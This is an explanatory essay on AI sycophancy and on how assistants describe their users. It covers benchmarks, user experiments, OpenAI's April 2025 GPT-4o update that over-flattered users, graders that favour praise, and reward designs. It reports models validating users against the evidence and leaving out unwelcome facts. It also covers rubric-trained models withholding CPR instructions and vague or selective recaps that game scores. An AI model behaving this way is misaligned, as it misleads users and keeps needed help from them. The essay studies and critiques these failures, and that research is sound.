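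Complaints are a poor guide to which failures are most common. People can post Claude's bedtime advice without embarrassment because it makes only Claude look silly, but someone whose assistant calls them narcissistic may not want to share that with strangers. Users have little reason to complain about undeserved compliments, so these may rarely appear in incident reports.

Rare failures are also easy to miss before release. If one summary in 10,000 is offensive, an employee who reads 300 random summaries has only about a 3% chance of finding one, yet an app that sends a summary to 2 million people will offend about 200 of them. The company would have to check about 30,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding an offensive one before release.

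A known incident shows where to look for similar problems. Fable could have given its model thousands of invented reading lists dominated by Black authors, disabled characters or gay romances, then checked the summaries for advice about what the reader should read instead. It could have run the same test on lists dominated by white men to see whether the model ever told those readers to read other kinds of authors.

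## Tests of how models describe and flatter users

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Fable would have built a small one if it had run thousands of invented reading lists through its model. Researchers have built benchmarks for flattery and for stigma, but most of them score models' advice, so they only indirectly test how models describe users.

### Flattery as protecting the user's face

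Older tests of sycophancy checked whether a model agreed with claims that had a known answer, such as that Nice is the capital of France. That method can't handle "Was I wrong to keep my client waiting?", because there is no correct answer to look up. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore went back to Goffman's idea of face. They define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, and they measure four kinds:

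- Validation sycophancy reassures users about their feelings or point of view.
- Indirectness sycophancy hedges when the user needs clear guidance.
- Framing sycophancy accepts the user's assumptions without questioning them.
- Moral sycophancy takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For validation, indirectness and framing, they usually compare the model with people who answered the same question:

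score = share of the model's replies that show the behavior − share of human replies that show it

A score of zero means the model does it as often as people do. GPT-4o judged each reply, and on a sample of 450 it agreed with the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time.

The benchmark covered 11 models from 2025 or earlier. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They gave indirect advice in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. The benchmark also included 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was wrong. The gap was about as large on these posts, even though voters had blamed the poster in every case.

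A model might have different moral standards from Reddit's voters. To rule this out, the researchers took 1,591 posts in which voters had decided the poster wasn't in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. On average, the models told both narrators that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of pairs. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. Some retellings may have made the other party look better than they deserved, which would make it more reasonable to clear both narrators, but that can't easily explain why the rates differ so much between models.

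Framing sycophancy is the kind closest to describing a person. Across 3,777 statements that each contained a questionable assumption, the models did not challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. One statement called a girlfriend "psycho", and GPT-5 answered, "Instead of labels, it helps to look at specific behaviors." That is also good advice for an assistant describing its user. But GPT-5 left assumptions unchallenged more often than any other model tested, about 95% of the time. A user who writes "I'm such a quitter" is also making an assumption, and an assistant that accepts it is being sycophantic in this sense, even if its reply isn't flattering.

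A low score on ELEPHANT doesn't guarantee a good reply. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for counting warmth as sycophancy. In one experiment, replies written to score as low as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave users an appropriate amount of validation. Garbled replies are also a problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran ELEPHANT on models at successive stages of training, and so many replies from the early stages were garbled that it also reported rates for the coherent ones alone.

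Models also have trouble striking a balance when asked to. Cheng, Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less validating where appropriate, but on advice questions its validation rose from 56 to 71 points above the human rate. After a similar instruction about framing, its rate of accepting users' framing fell from 34 points above the human rate to 58 points below, so it questioned nearly everyone's assumptions.

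### What approval does to the person who gets it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used a narrower measure, counting how often 11 models explicitly approved of something the user had done or planned to do. The models approved in 51% of cases where Reddit voters had blamed the user, and in 47% of cases where a statement described something harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

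The paper's main figure, that models approved 49% more often than people, is easy to misread because the 49% must be a difference in percentage points. People approved in 39% of their answers to general requests for advice, and The Decoder reports that the models were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate. The models' average must therefore be close to 87%, more than double the human figure. A relative increase of 49% would give only about 58%.

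This rate leaves out replies that didn't take a clear side. For a typical model, it is based on 885 of the 3,027 answers. The comparison with people also depends on whose answers were used. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the human answers came from the writers of top-voted Reddit replies and from professional columnists, who may well be blunter than a friend.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each person got a model that either approved or disapproved of their side in a conflict. The table shows the difference that approval made, in points on a seven-point scale.

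| What participants did | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a conflict and read a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined a conflict and read a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, probably because people already had opinions about them. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

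Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label significantly changed these effects. A recap should still have an AI label, but the label probably won't stop users from believing the praise.

Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They often called the approving model objective or fair, and they were more willing to use it again. A developer who chose between two recaps by asking users which was better could therefore end up with the more flattering one.

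The experiments had no neutral condition, so disapproval may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If recaps work the same way, users could take one that lists the 4 finished projects and leaves out the other 16 as approval of leaving those 16 open. The researchers also took their measurements right after a single conversation. And in the live chats, nobody knew the other side of the story, so some participants may have been right to feel sure of themselves.

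### Profiles that make a model more agreeable

An assistant with a memory profile has more information about the user than any model in those experiments had. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and Penn State, tested the effect of such information. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, making an average of 90 queries each.

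The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts from Reddit in which voters had blamed the narrator. Each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" The model answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile that a model had summarized from that history. GPT-4o judged whether each answer suggested at all that the user had done something wrong, and answers that didn't were counted as sycophantic.

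| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

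With a memory profile, Gemini would excuse the user in about 75% of answers, up from 30%. The result for GPT 5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, suggests that this increase isn't inevitable.

A flattering profile of a user could make later advice more flattering too. If an assistant has stored "fearless explorer who follows their curiosity", it can use that description to excuse the user when they ask whether they were wrong to start another project while a client was waiting. The user may then repeat the excuse in later chats, and the assistant may record it in the next version of the profile as something the user believes.

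Jain and colleagues didn't test for such a loop, and some of their results suggest that the content of a profile matters less than this explanation implies. Three of the models became more agreeable even when the background consisted of unrelated conversations with no information about the user. How accurately a model could describe a student's personality also made no significant difference. Unlike the chat history, the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers think instructions like this may matter more than the background itself.

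A follow-up could separate these causes by keeping the instruction the same and changing only the profile. The profile would be "started 20 projects and finished 4" in one version, "fearless explorer" in another, and blank in a third. If all three made the model equally agreeable, rewording profiles wouldn't help much, and developers should look at the instruction instead.

The study also had two of the models write a paragraph guessing at each student's personality. Most students rated the guesses as somewhat or very accurate. These ratings are weak evidence because of the Barnum effect, and the students didn't rate a paragraph about somebody else for comparison. The memory profiles came from a simple published method, so the ones in commercial assistants may behave differently.

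### Which goals a model's wording serves

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* estimates what a model gives up when it flatters, which counting flattering replies doesn't reveal. It uses Yoon and colleagues' equation for polite speech, which weighs informing the listener, pleasing them and appearing well-meaning. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did nearly the same task as Yoon's participants, picking one of eight phrases for a speaker to use about, for example, someone's cake. The researchers then calculated which weights best explained the choices.

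Without special instructions, models that reasoned before answering showed a more informative style than models that didn't. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a short research project by Wang, similarly reports less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

When the researchers told the models to make the listener feel good, the models put less weight on informing and more on appearances. Instructions like this affected the models more than they had affected people in the original study. The paper suggests that sycophancy may have a recognizable pattern, in which a model tries hard to look kind but puts little weight on informing the listener or making them feel better. If so, a developer could watch for it in recaps that repeatedly use phrases like "you explore widely before you settle".

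The signature needs more testing, since it came from models told to please, and the researchers haven't yet tried it on models trained to be sycophantic. Choosing among eight phrases is also much simpler than writing a recap. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) makes this criticism of polite-speech models in general.

### Stigma that contains no offensive words

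Fable's filters missed its worst summaries because the insults were implied. *SDARE-BENCH* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind of language. It has 1,138 single-user messages and 1,388 group conversations, most of which involve one of 93 stigmatized characteristics or circumstances. Models wrote the texts with guidance from experts, and every text passed five filters for harmful content.

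Eight models first had to determine whether a text contained stigma and what form it took. They correctly determined whether stigma was present 69% of the time for single messages and 74% for group conversations. They were worse at identifying its form, naming the right stereotype 41% of the time in group conversations.

The models then replied to the same texts in the role of an assistant. Their replies expressed stigma in 31% of cases for single users and 69% for groups, and the models rarely pushed back. The rate was 97.5% when every other speaker in a group supported the one expressing stigma.

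How often replies expressed stigma depended heavily on the user's role, which is the most useful result for an assistant that describes its user. Replies expressed stigma 69% of the time when the user had expressed it about someone else, 25% when users applied it to themselves, and 13% when the user was its target. Someone who writes "I can't finish anything, that's just what ADHD people are like" is applying stigma to themselves, and the assistant may agree.

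The models almost never added stigma when the text had none. This is reassuring, but the test doesn't cover recaps, because no model was asked to describe the user. All eight models also had public weights, since Fong and colleagues had used GPT and Gemini models to write the texts and kept them out of the evaluation.

A test can miss stigma if it restricts how the model answers. Fong and colleagues also ran an older benchmark that allows only "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and just 2.4% of the answers showed stigma. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but a test of descriptions should probably let the model write freely.

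### Tests that come close

There doesn't seem to be a public benchmark that grades whether an assistant's description of its user is accurate, complete and fairly worded. Several projects cover part of this:

- *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) introduces a benchmark that grades written profiles of users for their grounding in the data and for fluency and professional tone. A profile could call someone unreliable in fluent, professional prose.
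- *CLEAR* (2026) checks inferred interests against a list that users have confirmed, and checks each interest against events in the user's history. Interests are easier to confirm than traits, and less likely to offend.
- *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces a user's profile with those of similar or random users to see whether the model's output depends on whose profile it has.

The closest test is *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 people at one organization. OpenAI's o1 model read each person's workplace messages and meeting transcripts, collected examples of how they communicated, and used these to fill out a personality-style questionnaire about them. The participants filled out the same questionnaire about themselves, then compared their answers with the model's and read its evidence for each one.

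The two sets of answers agreed moderately well, but the model consistently rated people too high on desirable traits. So a model may flatter users even when it uses evidence to fill in a fixed questionnaire. Seeing the evidence helped participants catch mistakes and also led some to change their ratings of themselves. Those changes could reflect insight or deference, and only a record of what the participants did could help distinguish the two.

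### A test built from the 20 projects

A fuller test could use invented project logs, because the test's writers would know everything that happened in them. In one log, a user might start 20 projects and finish 4, with several of the others too recent to be finished and a client waiting for an invoicing tool. The model would write a recap from the log, and graders would score it on six measures.

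Graders would first check each claim in the recap against the log. "You started 20 projects and finished 4" passes, but "you are a fearless explorer" fails because no entry supports it. Graders should count the unsupported claims instead of reporting a percentage, because a model can raise the percentage by adding trivial true claims. If 1 claim in 5 is unsupported, the recap is 80% accurate. Adding 15 trivial true claims makes it 95% accurate but just as misleading. Accuracy can't be the only measure, since a recap with almost no claims would still score well.

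They would also check whether the recap left out an important unwelcome fact. The people who write the log would decide beforehand which facts matter, and the main one here is that a client is waiting. A model could pass by listing everything and mentioning the client in the ninth paragraph, so the test should limit the recap's length and ask a reader what the user ought to do next. A model could also learn to warn every user that someone may be waiting, so some logs should have no client, and a warning there would count as a mistake.

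The next test keeps the log the same and changes only what users have said about themselves, such as their age, religion or a diagnosis. If the model calls one user "curious" and another "disorganized" for the same 16 open projects, the identity is affecting the description. Wording varies from run to run, so the test needs many recaps for each identity. A model that insults everyone equally would pass. Fable's model might pass too, because it seems to have insulted readers without being told their race, so testers should also vary clues in the log itself, such as the subjects of the projects. Some differences are fair, since a user who has mentioned ADHD and asked for help finishing things may want different suggestions from one who hasn't.

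People from the groups concerned should then rate the wording, because developers may miss implied insults that the target would notice. An average rating can hide the fact that a recap insulted a few people, so raters should explain low ratings. Raters may also prefer bland or flattering text, and an insult to the invented user they are reading about hurts them less than an insult to themselves would.

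For the fifth measure, real users try to pick their own recap out of five, rather than out of two, with names and dates removed. A user who guessed would be right 20% of the time, and if 100 users all guessed, 28 or more would be right only about 3% of the time.

Asking users to pick their own recap from several is less vulnerable to flattery than asking them whether a recap is accurate. If five users see the same five recaps, one about each of them, and all pick the most flattering one, only one user is right and the score is 20%, the same as guessing. But users may recognize their recap by its subject rather than by how it describes them. The only beekeeper in the group will find the recap about bees even if everything else in it is wrong, so the other four recaps should come from people with similar projects. Picking a recap also doesn't show that the user approves of it. A user might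 immediately pick out "you are a quitter" if they have heard it before.

Finally, the developer should randomly assign users to different recaps and measure what they do weeks later. How often they return to the assistant is a poor measure, since participants in the Science experiments were more willing to return to a model that flattered them. Whether they finish the projects they had said they wanted to finish is a better measure, but users who quit the app can distort it. In a hypothetical test, 500 users get a blunt recap, 100 of them quit, and 200 of the remaining 400 finish a project. Another 500 get a gentle recap, all of them stay, and 225 finish one. The blunt recap has the higher completion rate among users who stayed (50% to 45%), but the lower rate among everyone who received a recap (40% to 45%) if those who quit finished nothing. The developer would need to contact the users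 who quit to find out whether they finished a project.

### When the grader likes praise too

Checking thousands of recaps by hand is expensive, so a developer will probably use a model for much of the grading. That model may have the same weakness as the one it grades. GPT-4o was the judge in both ELEPHANT and Jain and colleagues' study, but in ELEPHANT it also validated people whom Reddit voters had blamed more often than any other model tested.

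The results still have some value because GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human judges fairly well on a narrow question, such as whether a reply validates the user. A vaguer question would leave more room for the grader's bias. A grader biased toward praise may say yes when asked whether "fearless explorer" is a good description of someone with 20 projects. It would be safer to ask which log entry shows that the user was fearless.

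Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) runs ELEPHANT's measures with three judges and takes the majority vote. If each judge were independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three made the same mistakes because they had learned to rate the same kind of writing highly, that figure would stay at 20%.

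A developer can test for this bias by planting errors. Fong and colleagues ran a similar check on the model that scored replies in SDARE-Bench. In 100 group conversations, they replaced only the assistant's reply with one that expressed no stigma. The share marked as stigmatizing fell from 98% to zero, so the scores depended on the reply and not just on the conversation around it. For recaps, the developer could write pairs that differ only in one unsupported compliment and have the grader score each for accuracy. If the version with the compliment doesn't score lower, people should do the grading.

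## Training a model to be accurate and tactful

A grader that gives high scores to unsupported compliments is more harmful in training than in a test, because the model learns to write more of them. OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when ChatGPT's users did some of the grading.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On April 27, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

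OpenAI also explained that its chat models first learn to imitate good answers written by people or other models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

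OpenAI's April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including one to memory, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, not an experiment, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

User ratings could contribute to flattery. A user can click thumbs-up on "You are a fearless explorer" without checking any of their projects, and the developer can't learn from the click that the recap left out a waiting client. Training can also turn a slight preference into a constant habit. Suppose users prefer a flattering recap to a plain one in 55% of comparisons. A model that learns to write whatever is most likely to win will flatter every time. Developers usually limit how far this training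 can move a model, so the real shift would be smaller.

OpenAI missed the problem partly because its checks relied on similar evidence. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials by measures like thumbs-up clicks and usage, which flattery can raise. None of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong.

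*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI and thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. But ignoring the buttons would waste some information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A developer could treat a thumbs-down as a reason to check the recap against the log, and then train the model only on what the check finds. That way, the model wouldn't learn to hide an accurate count just because a user disliked it.

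### What people reward when they compare answers

Developers also train models on comparisons, in which someone reads two answers and picks the better one. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, studied which traits these choices favor. They had a model decide which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, such as confidence, and then checked whether people had preferred that answer. For each of 40 traits, they calculated

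strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs where the trait applied. Agreement is how often people preferred the answer with more of the trait in those pairs. A strength of zero means the trait doesn't help predict what people chose, and a negative strength means people tended to choose the answer with less of it.

The table shows some of the results for three collections of comparisons. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare models, PRISM covers controversial topics and has demographically diverse raters, and in MultiPref, experts and non-experts judge the same answers.

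| The answer... | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| is more factually correct | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| compliments the user's question | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| agrees more with the user | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| has a more avoidant tone | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

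Direct compliments hardly mattered, which counts against the idea that models flatter mainly because raters reward praise. But a low strength can also mean that a trait is rare. If compliments applied in only 4% of pairs and people preferred them in 75% of those, the strength would be only 0.02. Compliments could matter much more in a recap, where every sentence is about the user. The trait also concerns praise for a question, and people may react differently to praise for their character.

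More worryingly, people in Chatbot Arena tended to choose confident answers and reject ones that acknowledged uncertainty. If users judge recaps the same way, they will prefer "You stop when the novelty wears off" to "The log doesn't show why you stopped", even though only the second is accurate. These are correlations, and people probably chose some confident answers because they were also correct.

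Models have complimented users' questions less since 2025. Findeis and colleagues also compared newer models with GPT-4o on this behavior. A score of zero means that a model gives about as many compliments as GPT-4o, not that it gives none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far higher (0.55), but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.03. OpenAI's chat models went from 0.20 for GPT-5 to about zero for GPT-5.3, and the Claude models stayed near zero throughout.

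OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's personality block a release. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

### Written rules

A developer has to write down how it wants a model to behave if it doesn't want users' approval to decide that. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document most recently updated in August 2026, consists mostly of instructions to the company's models. An expanded version from February 2025 told models to be a "firm sounding board" for users, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

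OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can adjust its tone to suit the conversation, but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only if someone explicitly tells it to. For a recap, this would mean choosing gentler words for a user who seems upset, while still making clear that 16 of the 20 projects are open.

In its August update, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI doesn't mention recaps in its notes, but both changes apply naturally to them. For example, a user who says "I'm such a quitter" is stating an unsupported premise, and a model working from a project log is limited because the log can't show motives.

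*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of OpenAI's guidelines in which a model that refuses a request should never be "preachy", and a model that helps in a dangerous situation must not be judgmental about it. OpenAI's release notes describe no rule against telling users that they have a condition. The closest guidance, from October 2025, concerns users who show signs of delusions or mania. The model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas, which it can do without naming a disorder. A company that makes recaps would need a more specific rule, such as never applying a clinical term to a user who hasn't raised it.

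Under the Spec, the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the user's request outranks the default rule against abuse. That seems right, since friends also insult each other by agreement, although a roast still shouldn't invent facts about the user. But a developer's instructions outrank a user's, so the Spec also seems to let an app request a roast that its users never asked for, as Fable did. A developer that follows the Spec would still need its own rule requiring the user's consent.

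Models don't always follow the rules written for them. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update, and the company acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach the opposite. Ahmed and colleagues tested how well companies' models followed their own rules, using 20 prompts for each rule and a model from the same company to judge the responses. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The prompts included hard cases, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. Google's rules came from a 2022 research chatbot, and its newer models may never have trained on them.

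OpenAI has since published its own test, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the current Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote later. The test has 596 prompts for 225 rules, or fewer than three per rule, so a high overall score is weak evidence of how a model would describe its user.

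### Ways to teach the rules

One approach is to have people who are good at feedback, such as experienced teachers or the clinicians who explain test results, write pairs of recaps and mark the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write recaps like the preferred ones. Each pair should differ in as few ways as possible, so that the model learns the intended lesson:

| Better | Worse | Lesson |
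|---|---|---|
| "You started 20 projects and finished 4" | "You are a fearless explorer" | Leave out traits that the log can't support |
| "16 are open, and a client is waiting for one" | "16 are open" | Include what the user needs to know |
| "You often move on before a project is finished" | "You are a quitter" | Describe the behavior |
| "You finished all 6 projects, 2 of them early. Well done" | "You finished all 6 projects" | Praise people who have earned it |

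Without the last pair, a model might learn to avoid praise altogether. The writers also need to vary the length, because all four better versions here are longer than the worse ones, and a model could simply learn to write more.

Expert raters may be slightly less prone to this. In MultiPref, the strength of the preference for longer answers was about 0.31 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. But the experts didn't specialize in giving feedback, and no published study seems to have tested training on pairs like the ones above.

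People can't write a pair for every situation, so a developer might have a model grade drafts against a rubric. Guo and Wolfe use this method to test models. Their grader reads the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the middle score is 6 or 7. Repeating the grading reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that affects all five scores. To check the rubrics, the researchers wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared these labels with the grader's verdicts.

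Training a model with such a grader is riskier than testing one with it, because the model may learn to satisfy the rubric's wording but miss its purpose. Ahmed and colleagues found an example in a rule about preventing imminent harm. The rule required models to add a disclaimer, stick to generic advice and avoid being prescriptive, so the judges marked down models that explained how to perform CPR. A model trained on those scores could have learned to withhold lifesaving instructions. A rule like "never make the user feel judged" could similarly teach a model to leave out the waiting client.

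A third option is to let users adjust the balance between candor and sensitivity. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, have users divide their priorities among sensitivity, empathy, non-judgment, truthfulness and helpfulness, with weights that add up to one. The system works in two stages:

1. The researchers train a copy of a model on harmful answers, find the parameters that changed most, and shift the original model's parameters in the opposite direction.
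2. As the adjusted model writes, a second model trained on the five qualities changes the probability of each word to suit the user's weights.

Suppose the adjusted model gives "explored" a 60% probability of following "You" and "left" a 40% probability. The second model, set to favor truthfulness, gives them 20% and 80%. At the simplest setting, the system multiplies the two probabilities for each word and rescales the results to total 100%, which raises "left" to 73%.

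ProSocialAlign outperformed strong existing models on five safety benchmarks, but those benchmarks didn't test descriptions of users. Its design would also need to change before it could write recaps, because a user could set the adjustable weight for truthfulness to zero, and the first stage targets harmful answers rather than false ones.

The quickest method is to change the instructions in the product's prompt. OpenAI did this on the Sunday before it restored the old GPT-4o, and used a new system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. But instructions can push a model too far, as happened when Cheng, Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o to question people's assumptions, and Banerjee and colleagues argue that instructions easily stop working when someone rephrases a request. They are probably most useful for telling the model facts about the product that training can't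 supply, such as that a manager will read the report.

### A worked reward

Whichever method a developer uses, it has to decide how much a pleasant description is worth compared with an accurate one. Suppose a grader scores each recap from 0 to 1 on three measures. Support is how well the log backs up its claims, coverage is how much of the important information it includes, and comfort is how pleasant it is to read. A developer who mostly wants happy users might choose

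reward = 0.1 × support + 0.1 × coverage + 0.8 × comfort

Here are four recaps of the same log, with invented scores:

- Flattering: "You are a fearless explorer."
- Plain with context: "You started 20 projects and finished 4. Most of the others are recent, but a client is waiting for the invoicing tool."
- Harsh: "You finished only 4 of 20 projects, and you're letting a client down."
- Selective: "You finished 4 projects this quarter."

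| Recap | Support | Coverage | Comfort | Reward | With a minimum for support | With minimums for support and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Plain with context | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.745 | **0.745** | **0.745** |
| Harsh | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Selective | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.95 | **0.88** | **0.88** | 0.12 |

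The flattering description scores 0.84 and the plain recap scores 0.745. If support and coverage keep equal weights, flattery scores higher whenever comfort has more than about 71% of the total weight. The developer could lower that weight, but the right value would depend on the scores, and a sufficiently pleasant falsehood might still score higher.

Requiring a minimum level of support is safer. For example, if comfort counts only when support is at least 0.8, the flattering recap loses its 0.8 points for comfort and its score falls to 0.04, well below the plain recap's.

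The selective recap still gets the highest reward in the table, 0.88, because everything in it is true, even though it leaves out the 16 open projects and the client. Coverage therefore needs its own minimum. If comfort is rewarded only when coverage is also at least 0.7, the selective recap's reward falls to 0.12 and the plain recap gets the highest reward.

If the support score is an average, a recap with nine accurate counts and one "This looks like ADHD" could score 0.9 and pass the minimum. The minimum should apply to each claim separately, or at least to each trait label and diagnostic label.

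Another solution is to cap the reward for comfort. If comfort scores above 0.7 count as 0.7, the flattering recap gets 0.60 and the selective one 0.68, so the plain one scores highest without any minimums. The margin is small, and different scores could reverse the result. But the cap still makes sense because a recap should avoid hurting people needlessly and doesn't have to delight them.

This proposal depends on a grader that can recognize unsupported praise and on companies' willingness to adopt it. Georgetown Law argues that companies have strong tools against sycophancy but are unlikely to use them without outside pressure, because doing so may conflict with how they make money. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimizing answers for users' benefit instead of revenue. If it published the minimums it uses for recaps, outsiders could check whether the recaps meet that commitment.

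### Whose idea of tact?

People also disagree about what is comfortable, and the comfort score hides this. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users from every culture.

Averaging users' comfort ratings can produce a recap that few of them would choose. Suppose half of users prefer bluntness and rate a blunt recap 0.9 and a gentle one 0.3. The other half rate the blunt recap 0.2 and the gentle one 0.8. Both recaps average 0.55, so a noncommittal recap that everyone rates 0.6 would score higher than either. If each user got the style they preferred, the average would be 0.85.

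The preference data offer some evidence that people differ in how much they value politeness. The preference for more polite answers had a strength of 0.15 in PRISM but only 0.01 in Chatbot Arena. PRISM's raters were more diverse, but they were also discussing controversial subjects, where almost anyone might value politeness more. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to culture and how much to topic.

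It is better for an assistant to ask users how direct to be than to guess from their name, language or country. Guesses would often be wrong and sometimes insulting, since plenty of people from countries known for bluntness dislike criticism. ChatGPT already lets users choose a style and adjust its warmth, and an assistant could offer the same choice before it writes a recap. To check that the setting changes only the tone, a developer could show the blunt and gentle versions to different readers and ask both groups how many projects are open and whether anyone is waiting on the user.

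Users can also have preferences about what to measure. Some would consider 4 finished projects out of 20 a failure, while others start projects mainly to learn from them. A gentler tone won't help the second group if the assistant still treats finishing as the goal, so it should also ask users what they want measured.

### Does tact training teach evasion?

Critics could object that a model trained to be tactful will learn to avoid saying anything specific. A vague sentence is hard to disprove and unlikely to offend, so it can score well on both support and comfort. A careless grader might give "You explore widely before you settle" high marks on both. The CPR example shows that a cautious rule can reward generic advice over useful help.

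The evasion may also be subtle. Goedecke expects a model to work out what a user is capable of and offer "interesting-but-ultimately-unthreatening feedback". For example, an assistant could criticize the user's file names in a recap but not mention the client, and the recap would still seem candid.

Developers can catch evasive recaps by asking someone who has read only the recap what the user should do next. A reader of "You explore widely before you settle" couldn't answer, and neither could a reader of the note about file names. If the coverage score depends on these answers, vagueness lowers the model's score as much as omission does.

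This test shouldn't penalize the assistant for admitting uncertainty. A grader may mistake "The log doesn't show why you stopped" for evasion, even though it accurately tells the user what the assistant doesn't know. The test should therefore include some questions that can't be answered from the log, with "The log doesn't show this" as the correct response.

Tact sometimes requires silence, which makes the objection harder to dismiss completely. A recap of someone's projects doesn't need to mention the breakup they told the assistant about in March, but a model rewarded for including everything would probably bring it up. The training logs should include both private details like this one, which the model is penalized for repeating, and unwelcome facts that it has to include, like the waiting client.
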